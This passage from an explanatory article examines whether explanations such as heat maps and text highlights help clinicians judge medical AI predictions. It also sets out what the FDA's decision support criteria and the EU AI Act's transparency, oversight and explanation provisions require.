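They argue that a heat map may show that part of a lung mattered to a prediction of pneumonia, but not what the model found there. It could have been the cloudy patch a radiologist would look for, or something irrelevant in the same place. Readers have to guess, and they tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. A highlight on "hypertension" can lead readers to the same assumption.

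The explanation is also an approximation and can contain errors. A clinician who doubts a prediction and consults a map has two outputs that may be wrong and no way to check either. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough testing of the model's performance, including at other sites and for different groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. The three authors accept that explanations can help developers and auditors, but object to requiring them for clinical use.

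Testing shows only how accurate a model is on average. If it is right about 90% of notes, the clinician still doesn't know whether the current note is among the other 10%. Explanations would help with this only if they made errors easier to identify, and in the respiratory failure study they did not do so reliably. A well-calibrated probability might work better, though *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) warns that language models are often too confident when they are wrong.

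Testing can also miss a fault present in both the training and test data. If priests visit dying patients in every hospital in the test set, the mortality model will pass. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* also cites DeGrave and colleagues, who used saliency maps and image-generating networks to examine models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They found that the models relied on incidental features of the images, which explained why the models failed at new hospitals. This is a strong case for using explanations in auditing, and Ghassemi and colleagues would agree.

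Other critics agree that explanations added afterwards give false security, but they do not think testing is enough. They want developers to use models that people can follow directly, wherever such models exist. This is often possible for a risk score based on ten measurements but much harder for free text. Even for Steerling-8B, the language model designed for this purpose, the explanations rely on concepts whose names may mislead.

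The evidence so far favours Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps for individual patients. Their argument is weaker when the highlight leads to something the reader can check, such as a sentence that justifies the diagnosis code I10 (hypertension). It applies in full to predictions such as death in hospital, because the reader can't check a future event against the note.

### What US and EU rules require

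In the United States, explanations become an issue when a developer wants to keep software exempt from the rules for medical devices. According to the FDA, this exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, replaced a version published just over three weeks earlier. Its recommendations are not binding, but the criteria in the law are.

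The software has to meet four criteria. The one about explanations requires the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). This is meant to keep them from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends meeting this criterion by having the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Most of this concerns the software in general, and none of it tests whether the reasons shown for one patient are the reasons the model used. A program could probably meet the criterion by showing the relevant passage and the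 guideline that applies to it, even if a language model had reached the recommendation in another way.

The agency's approach fits the use of highlights to find and check a passage. According to the National Law Review, under the 2026 guidance the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. When an alarm warns that a patient may die within hours, a clinician has little time to review it independently, however good the highlights are.

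Many of the tools described above could not use the exemption. Another of its four criteria rules out software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray and skin models would count as devices. The same law has a separate exclusion for billing software, so a program that only suggests codes for claims may not have to meet the independent-review criterion. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) adds that existing guidance on decision support was not written for large general-purpose models.

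Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its output. Under this wording, a system could comply without explaining individual outputs.

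The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those that prioritise emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, including many medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. The hospital or other deployer must explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems classed as high-risk because of their listed use. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, so it would usually not apply to a diagnostic device. The right concerns the decision people made with the AI's help, not the model's internal computation.

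Neither set of rules requires explanations to be faithful in the technical sense. The American criterion requires a basis that a professional can review. The European wording comes somewhat closer to requiring faithfulness, because a map that misrepresents the model would make its output harder to interpret correctly, but the Act does not specify a measure of faithfulness or a minimum score.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is more relevant to the experimental results. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. A developer could test this as Jabbour and colleagues did, by giving clinicians some wrong predictions and counting how often they reject those predictions with and without the map.
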